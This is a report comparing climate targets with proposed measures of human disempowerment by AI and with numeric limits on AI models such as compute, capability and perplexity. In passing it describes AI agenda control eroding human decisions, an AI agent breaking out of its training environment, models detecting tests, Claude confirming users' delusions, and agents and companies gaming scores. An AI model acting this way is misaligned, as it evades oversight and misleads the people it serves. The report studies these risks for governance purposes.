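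Governments haven't agreed on a response. At the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, a draft of the main decision expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C and resolved to limit the size and duration of any overshoot. Countries never adopted this draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). In the final hours, the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

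### Whether the numbers changed behaviour

Supporters of the Paris Agreement usually point to the fall in projected warming. According to the Antalya draft, some projections from before the agreement were "more than 4°C", compared with about 2.6°C if countries carry out their current plans. e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* gives an earlier figure of as much as 5°C and quotes Bill Hare, the head of Climate Analytics, as saying that the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations".

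These comparisons exaggerate the change. The highest early figures describe a world with little or no climate policy and heavy coal use, while the recent ones describe actual policies or pledges. In 2015 Climate Action Tracker's own estimate for the policies then in force was about 3.6°C. Projected warming has fallen by 0.9°C from that estimate. That is still a big improvement, more than the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C, but well short of the fall of at least 1.4°C that the Antalya draft implies.

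Some of the fall also reflects changes in method. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies dropped from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, and *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes part of the progress to updated calculations.

Actual emissions are a better test because they don't depend on a forecast. They grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been about 5 billion tonnes (8%) higher in 2025. The slowdown coincides with the Paris Agreement, but also with the end of China's boom in heavy industry, which had driven much of the growth since 2000. Slower growth in emissions also doesn't lower the temperature. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

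Cheap solar power has probably lowered the projections more than any other development. Governments helped make it cheap, especially Germany's, which subsidized solar power heavily from 2000, and China's, which supported its manufacturers. The European Union had adopted the 2°C limit by then, so the limit may have contributed a little. But both countries also wanted new industries, and buyers have reason to choose the cheapest electricity with or without a temperature limit.

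The influence of the numbers is easiest to see in law. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions around mid-century. The British government then asked its climate advisers to update their advice, and in 2019 Parliament replaced its target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050 with net zero by the same year. By 2026, 140 countries had announced net zero targets, according to Carbon Brief. Net zero would make little sense as a policy if temperature were not linked to cumulative emissions.

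Courts have used the numbers too. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the campaign group Urgenda, requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from IPCC work on how much rich countries would have to cut emissions to keep warming to about 2°C. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

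In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a national carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes, which government advisers had derived from a limit of 1.75°C. It found that the climate law would let the country use up most of this budget by 2030, and that people living after that would face drastic restrictions on their freedom. The court ordered parliament to amend the law, and within months Germany had moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In this case each step from the temperature limit to the change in the law is on record. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because the country had not set national limits on its emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise.

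Judges can compare a government's plan with a number much more easily than they can decide whether the plan prevents "dangerous" interference with the climate. But numbers are less useful to them when applied to smaller shares of global emissions. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, and in 2024 an appeal court overturned the order. The appeal judges agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no agreed percentage that they could apply to a single company.

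A stricter law is also only evidence that a government promised to cut emissions. To know how much the limits reduced emissions, we would need to see the same world without them, which is impossible. Comparing countries doesn't help much because nearly all of them joined the Paris Agreement. The governments that adopted the strictest targets were often those whose voters already cared about the climate, so they might have acted anyway. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), but UNEP is not a neutral judge of the treaty because it is a UN body.

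Since 2021, 1.5°C has replaced 2°C as the leading goal at the UN talks, and the International Court of Justice has since confirmed its priority. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies is 2.7°C, the same as in 2021, after a brief dip to 2.6°C. The estimate should have fallen if a stricter goal were enough to produce stricter policies. A war in Europe and the reversal of American policy may have cancelled out some of the new goal's effect. It seems more likely that the limits have mainly helped governments and courts that were already inclined to act, by giving them something definite to write into law, and have done little to move the rest.

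## Candidate measures of human disempowerment

Governments and courts could use climate numbers because scientists were already measuring emissions and temperature. There is no comparable record of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, so researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment must first decide what to measure. Their proposals range from simple percentages to a formula that produces a single score.

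### Shares of income, decisions and culture

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures for each part of society. Four of them show the range.

| Measure | Where the data would come from | What a rise would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of GDP | National accounts, if statisticians separated AI from other capital | Production depends less on human work |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Disclosure by companies | Managers steer their firms less |
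| Complexity of legislation | Published laws | People find the law harder to follow |
| Share of widely consumed content that AI creates | Media platforms, if they knew how each item was made | People shape culture less |

The paper names these measures and gives baselines for two of them in the United States, but it gives no figures for AI. US labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Both shares would fall if more of the economy consisted of machines producing things for other machines.

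Labour's share is the best measured of these quantities, but it is already hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues call it remarkably stable, while *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) cites research showing that it has fallen in most countries since the 1980s. That decline began before today's AI existed, so if the share falls further, economists will have to separate AI's effect from the older trend.

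Workers' incomes can also rise while their share of the economy falls. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and pays $60 billion of it in wages. Later it produces $300 billion and pays $90 billion in wages, while most of the rest is income from AI. Workers have 50% more money, but their share has dropped from 60% to 30%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that growth could hide it. But the income from AI goes to whoever owns the AI, and for now the owners are people. The wage share alone therefore can't show whether humans have lost influence to machines or most humans have lost it to a few shareholders.

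The share of corporate decisions made by AI systems is closer to what people mean by control, but it depends on what counts as a decision. If an AI system compares forty sites for a factory, recommends one and drafts the board paper, and the directors approve it in ten minutes, the company's records will show a human decision. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which accountants could probably measure more easily.

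The complexity of a law is easy to measure by counting its words and cross-references. Kulveit and colleagues use complexity as a proxy for whether humans can understand the law, but lobbyists and tax lawyers were complicating legislation long before AI. AI might also draft simpler laws, or explain complicated ones to people who can't afford a lawyer. A rise in complexity would therefore be a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence of disempowerment.

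A measure of AI's share of culture can give different results depending on whether it counts works or the attention they receive. AI could make 90% of the songs on a streaming service and get 5% of the listening, which is presumably why the proposal refers to "widely-consumed" content. Many works will also combine human and AI contributions, such as a novel that a person plotted and an AI system wrote.

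All these measures share a difficulty that Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, which is the lack of "external reference points" for many of the systems they want to measure. A thermometer maker can check the instrument in melting ice, but researchers could check a measure of human influence this way only if they knew from some other source how much influence people have. It is also unclear what full influence would look like, since most people in 1800 couldn't vote and no society has ever given its members complete control over its economy. Asking people whether they feel in control helps only a little, because the culture that shapes their answers is one of the things AI may be changing.

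### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research institute RAND, avoid part of this difficulty by looking at the structure of decisions. They base their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can get their way by acting together, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

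If a committee of five people decides by majority vote, any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. The organisation could then give seats to AI systems one at a time.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

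With two AI seats, the three humans can still decide without the machines if they all agree. With three AI seats, they can't, and the machines can decide without them. Humans lose most of their independent coalitions before that point, so someone tracking the first column would get a warning. If the AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, humans are in a weaker position than the table suggests. Two AI systems then need only one human ally, while a human who opposes them needs both other humans.

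Giving AI a vote, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, is one of three routes by which they expect human agency to erode. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, any two can decide, and if it shrinks to one, that person decides everything.

The remaining route is agenda control, where AI chooses the options that people vote on. Suppose a council of three must choose a use for an empty site. Ann prefers a park, then flats, then a car park. Ben prefers flats, then a car park, then a park. Cleo prefers a car park, then a park, then flats. Two of the three prefer the park to the flats, two prefer the flats to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the park.

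An AI system that schedules the votes can produce any of the three results. To get the flats, it first holds a vote between the park and the car park, which the car park wins, and then one between the car park and the flats, which the flats win. To get the park, it starts with the flats against the car park, then puts the flats, which win, against the park. Humans still cast every vote in the building, and a count of voting coalitions would show no change.

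Agenda control can work even on well-informed voters. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied voters who know everybody's preferences and anticipate later votes. An agenda setter who has no vote but can keep proposing alternatives to the current winner can gain what they call "dictatorial power" if the voters' preferences are open to this kind of manipulation. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people don't know about the options they never see.

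In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This describes a society where one AI system decides everything, but it also describes a military junta and even a committee that requires unanimity, where the only decisive coalition is the whole committee. The end state is therefore a measure of how concentrated power is, and a government using it would also need to check who is in the coalition.

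Boudreaux argues that such a state would be hard to leave because the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive and complicated.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers test how AI systems affect the number of humans in decisive coalitions, as they now test for dangerous capabilities. They want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations track these coalitions over time and check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which requires preserving the necessary expertise and institutions. For example, a hospital that wanted the option of switching off its diagnostic AI would have to keep employing doctors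 who can diagnose without it.

The model can be applied to a parliament or a company board because their voting rules are written down. Applying it to a ministry is harder, because a junior official who writes the first draft may have more influence than the person who signs it. Boudreaux suggests some signs that are easier to observe, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could use to assess each new AI model.

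Measures such as the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that staff reject, are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose caseworkers reject 80 of every 1,000 AI recommendations on benefit claims one year and only 10 the next. The AI may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the recommendations. An auditor could find out by planting some clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the staff catch. This narrow question has an external reference point because the auditor knows the right answers.

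Researchers haven't settled on the RAND framework. Two months after the RAND model appeared, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stated that gradual disempowerment still needed a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military AI alone.

### Evidence from conversations with AI

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) published measurements in *Who's in Charge?*, based on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, during a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

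The study counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these things to happen. An AI classifier rated each relevant conversation from none to severe. It would rate a conversation severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user handed over decisions in many areas of life.

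The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Across moderate and severe cases of all three kinds of distortion, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for those about software development.

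The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that conflicted with their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't necessarily report it to the chatbot.

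The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

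Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. A company that relied on customer satisfaction could therefore see its ratings rise as disempowerment got worse. Users gave lower ratings to conversations in which they had acted against their values, presumably because they regretted it, but they still gave above-average ratings to those in which they had adopted false beliefs.

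The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a weak test because there are only four levels. A classifier that always returned "mild" would pass it on every conversation that people didn't rate severe. Anthropic was also using its own models to assess another of its products. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. They have published their instructions to the classifier, so other companies could run the same measurement.

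A larger limitation is that the definition concerns individuals. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered in their sense, by understanding the situation and acting on authentic values within it. This makes the measure useful for judging an AI assistant, but a whole society could score well after losing all influence over its government. They suggest that effects on individuals could spread to society through work. If people who use AI outcompete those who don't, and their output reflects human values less faithfully, many small distortions could together change the economy and culture. They don't test whether this happens.

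### An integrated assessment model without influence

The closest relative of the climate models is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the research group that built it describes it as an integrated assessment model for AI automation. It has three parts:

- The first converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
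- The second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and how efficiently it does them.
- The third combines AI and human labour with capital and natural resources to produce economic output, some of which pays for more AI.

Like DICE, GATE computes the plan of saving and investment that is best for a representative household. It leaves out competition between AI companies.

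In Epoch AI's model, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model was released. Even under conservative assumptions, the world could automate most tasks within two decades. During that period the economy would grow by roughly 6% to 60% a year, which is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. With the default settings, the world immediately devotes a fifth of its output to AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. It advises reading the results as a description of the dynamics, not as precise predictions.

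Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion in some simulations. Modellers could lower such figures by adding more obstacles, but the article points out that they might then be forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

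None of GATE's outputs measures human influence. They include consumption, investment, the size of the largest AI training run and the share of tasks that AI has automated. The last of these comes closest, but it doesn't show who directs the AI. The model doesn't calculate wages or prices, so its users can't get labour's share of income from it either.

The deeper problem is that the model assumes the economy serves people. Its planner always chooses whatever is best for the household's consumption, even in the setting where workers displaced by AI never work again. The model therefore can't represent the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which the economy grows but serves human needs less and less. To include that possibility, modellers would need an equation relating automation to lost human influence, similar to the damage function in DICE. But they would lack the kind of evidence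 behind DICE's function, which is based on studies of past weather and harvests.

### One score with legal cut-offs

Some researchers are reluctant to put a number on human control at all. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them as a subtraction, then explain that neither quantity has an agreed scale and that the equation is only shorthand. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, goes much further with the Human Utility Factor, a score that regulators could calculate and enforce:

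score = agency × wellbeing × economic stability

The main input is the number of hours in a 40-hour week that automation affects. Another is the share of the saved hours that workers spend on family and rest. Workers lose the rest of the saved time, for instance because they have to take insecure jobs.

Kandasamy's middle case, loosely based on Canada, illustrates the formula. In it, automation affects 20 hours a week, and workers keep 70% of the saved time, split here equally between family and rest.

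| Component | How it is calculated | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | 0.89 for time kept × 0.95 for employment × 0.85 for wages | 0.72 |
| Wellbeing | Family time rises from 7 to 14 hours and rest from 8 to 15 | 1.94 |
| Economic stability | Output and inequality, adjusted for employment | 0.98 |

Multiplying the three gives about 1.37, compared with 0.90 without automation. According to Kandasamy, 20 hours is the best level of automation in this case. For a case based on the United States, where workers keep only 10% of the saved time, the best level is zero.

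From these results, Kandasamy proposes three cut-offs: a maximum level of automation, a minimum share of saved time that workers keep, and a minimum level of employment. Kandasamy suggests adding them to existing rules such as the European Union's AI Act. Official statistics cover employment and inequality, but not where the hours saved by automation go. Kandasamy would estimate this from government spending on job programmes and the coverage of collective bargaining, though neither directly measures whether workers have more free time.

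Kandasamy then tested the score in a simulated economy with three computer agents, representing government, industry and the population. One set of agents followed the formulas and came close to the intended optimum. Another set learned by trial and error, with the score as their only reward. In the American case, the learning agents pushed automation to between 30 and 40 hours a week. Wellbeing more than doubled because people had so much free time, while agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75 because pay dropped below a living wage. The overall score rose to between 1.4 and 1.7, well above anything the formulas' recommended policy achieved.

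In an example of Goodhart's law, the agents in this small simulation had satisfied the score but defeated its purpose, as Kandasamy acknowledges. Kandasamy concludes that regulators should enforce the minimum share of saved time separately, whatever the overall score.

That remedy leaves a deeper problem in the formula itself. Multiplying the components was meant to stop a gain in one from offsetting a loss in another, but it does this only when a component falls to zero. Otherwise, doubling wellbeing more than offsets losing a third of agency. The intended optimum has the same flaw. In the Canadian case above, the paper's equations put wages at 72% of their pre-automation level, below its living-wage floor of 85%. The trained agents went further in a direction the formula already favoured.

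The cut-offs are also less certain than an enforceable rule should be. With Kandasamy's inputs for the American case, the formula for the minimum share of saved time gives 24%. Kandasamy reports about 42% in the simulation section, presumably because some of the inputs there have different values. Kandasamy also leaves how quickly wellbeing rises when automation begins out of the formula, because wellbeing starts at 1. That rate matters wherever wellbeing starts, because it affects whether the first automated hour raises or lowers the score. Including it lowers the minimum to about 20%.

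All of this comes from one independent author's simulation, and no government has tried the score. Kandasamy acknowledges other limitations, including that the model ignores the ways AI can make workers more capable. Even a perfected version would mainly measure welfare, because its "agency" consists of time, employment and pay and leaves out voting, law and culture. A country where AI systems made every political decision could score very well if everybody had a short working week and a decent wage.

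### One index or many

Political scientists have faced a similar choice for decades. Democracy can't be measured directly either, and it has no universally accepted definition, according to a commentary in The Korea Times. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, combines many indicators into indices and uses them to rank countries. Denmark, Sweden and Norway rank highest in 2026.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, collects similar evidence but scores different aspects of democracy separately. Its *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) covers 174 countries from 1975 to 2025, draws on 155 indicators, and states that it "does not provide a single index". If a country's elections become fairer while its courts become weaker, the scores show one improvement and one decline, and readers have to decide which matters more.

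A pilot index of AI's threat to democracy shows how much an index's results can depend on how its indicators are combined. In *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, Snell, Mohamed and colleagues scored 27 countries on five kinds of vulnerability, including economic inequality, political polarisation and the state's capacity to regulate. They used 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 others. Denmark was rated safest, with 86.2 points, and China most exposed, with 28.6.

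New Zealand ranked tenth on an ordinary average of the five scores, but nineteenth on a geometric average, which multiplies the scores together and takes the fifth root. A geometric average penalises uneven results. A country with four scores of 90 and one of 30 has an ordinary average of 78 but a geometric average of only 72, so it would drop behind a country with 76 on everything. New Zealand was weak on polarisation. The choice between the two averages depends on whether strong institutions can make up for a divided public.

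Snell and colleagues say the rankings were otherwise almost always stable, and they call the index an early attempt. It measures how exposed a country is to leaders who might exploit AI, but it doesn't yet cover gradual disempowerment, which could happen without anyone intending it.

Existing democracy data would still be useful for tracking disempowerment, because they offer long records and methods that researchers have debated for years. But in *Recentring the demos in the measurement of democracy*, Hudson, who leads a team at International IDEA, repeats the political scientist Adam Przeworski's warning that indices based on expert judgements may measure little except the experts' biases. Experts who disagree about whether AI threatens human control would probably also disagree about how to score it.

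The indices might also miss the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic procedures could survive while losing their meaning, as politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. Such a country could hold free elections, keep its courts independent and still score about as well as Denmark on the indices.

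## Numerical limits already proposed for AI systems

Countries limit emissions partly because emissions are much easier to measure than the harm from a warmer climate. Governments and AI companies have taken a similar approach to AI models, with cutoffs based on the computing power used to build a model, the dangerous things it can do, and how well it predicts text. Lawmakers and companies usually call these cutoffs thresholds, but they are limits, since nobody has shown that anything changes suddenly when a model reaches them. Most are meant to prevent disasters such as AI-assisted biological attacks, and only one of the proposals mentions people's control over their future.

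### Computing power

Training compute is the number of calculations that computers perform to create a model. For a language model, it is roughly

compute = 6 × adjustable values in the model × pieces of text it learns from

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13), or about 10^26, operations. This would take about a month on 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second.

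The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations used in training. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. These rules place extra duties on developers of models above the threshold but don't ban the models.

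According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), compute has become the usual first test of which models need closer scrutiny. It is used as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Developers can calculate compute before training starts, and large amounts of it require expensive chips that are hard to hide.

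The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, has not worked well. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier of AI, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that a 10^26 threshold on its own would miss some capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

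Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. It believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold would probably bring more of its own models under the rules. That makes the recommendation more credible than most companies' advice on regulation, although McCandlish concedes that Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures. Regulators usually can't see them either, because AI companies tend to keep their training compute secret.

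Better algorithms explain most of the problem. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so lowering the limit tenfold would make up for only about two years of progress. A tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect whenever it is emitted, but an operation performed in 2026 produces more capability than one performed in 2023, so a fixed limit on operations becomes looser every year. McCandlish expects this to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

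### Dangerous capabilities

A limit can also apply to what a finished model can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union said they would also work on defining such thresholds. The companies could base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed one.

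Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since published safety frameworks that cover cyberattacks, a model's ability to act on its own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some also cover persuasion and deception.

Most of these limits are described in words rather than numbers, and the research behind them is seldom more exact. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still mainly qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting thresholds. The AI Act, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are.

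Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case to judge whether it increases a risk minimally or substantially. Suppose 20 of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory task using only the internet, and 26 of another 100 complete it with a model's help. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. Even if a larger trial confirmed it, someone would still have to decide whether six extra successes per hundred are substantial.

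Some researchers would rather set the limit on risk itself, meaning the probability of a harm and its severity. Nuclear engineers have used this approach since a large American study of reactor safety in 1975. If a reactor overheats only when two independent pumps both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of overheating that year is 1 in 10,000. The method works because engineers can list a reactor's parts and test them, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose AI system could fail.

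The probabilities are also guesses. If an attack requires three steps, and the estimate for each step could be three times too high or too low, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Raman and colleagues accept that such estimates may produce a very broad range and no clear line. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety on the cautious side, unlike the half degree that the German council added to its tolerable range. They leave setting the red lines to developers and governments.

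Unlike compute limits, capability limits don't become looser as algorithms improve. But they work only if tests reveal what a model can do, and a model that detects a test may behave differently. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to detect tests more often as they improve.

### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed a measure that AI companies could share. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

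The measure is meant as a proxy for general intelligence, because predicting the next line of a proof or program is hard without some understanding of it. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on parts of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and about eight months at the recent one. The test set is small, however, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement may have produced the sudden change in rate, though Mowshowitz (2026), who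 reports Ord's view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, so the range is an extrapolation from recent progress and not a known threshold. Under the proposal, companies would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

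In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

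They also argue that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. Countries that cut emissions alone complain of the same disadvantage. When an AI agent broke out of its training environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says set it back against its competitors.

The statement doesn't give a first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it also doesn't cover who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The climate negotiators of 1992 also agreed on a measurable quantity without setting a value for it, but they put the quantity in a treaty.

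Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. Language models overtook humans at predicting the next word years ago, so the measure can't show how they compare with people at other tasks.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because models read text in pieces called tokens and each company divides words differently. Suppose two models each give the correct word a 1 in 16 chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 1 in 4 chance, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any limit on perplexity per token. Measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts would solve most of this problem.

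### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss.

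*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's curve, which hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

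Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be brilliant at everything else. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, such as training data that makes predictions slightly worse without affecting useful abilities. Goodhart's law is a particular problem here because companies would want their models to score badly, which is easy to do on purpose.

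A limit could also cause problems even if companies complied with it. Kaplan expects companies would train smaller models to predict text and then rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A country that capped emissions from power stations but not from cars would have a similar problem.

Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still support the proposal. They agree that it is incomplete, and think companies could plausibly use reinforcement learning and similar methods alone to build an AI better than any human AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force. Someone could steal those discoveries, or a company could use them all at once when the limit was lifted. But they think a delay would be valuable even if progress later sped up, and that companies could extend an agreed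 standard to cover what it had left out. They would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance.

Losses and scores from 2023 to 2025 support Kaplan, since a limit on perplexity alone would have done little to slow progress then. Such a limit would do more now that text prediction is improving quickly again. Kaplan would replace it with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures would cover more of what matters, though a company could still train a model to do badly on the capability tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to how much of model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI.

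### Models below the line

A carbon budget can cover emissions from every source because they all mix in one atmosphere. The limits on AI, by contrast, apply to one model at a time, however many people use it. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is below both legal thresholds whether one office runs it or a million do. If a government let such a model decide benefit claims, ministers had it draft their laws, and employers replaced half of their staff with it, its training compute, perplexity and score on a test about biological weapons would not change.

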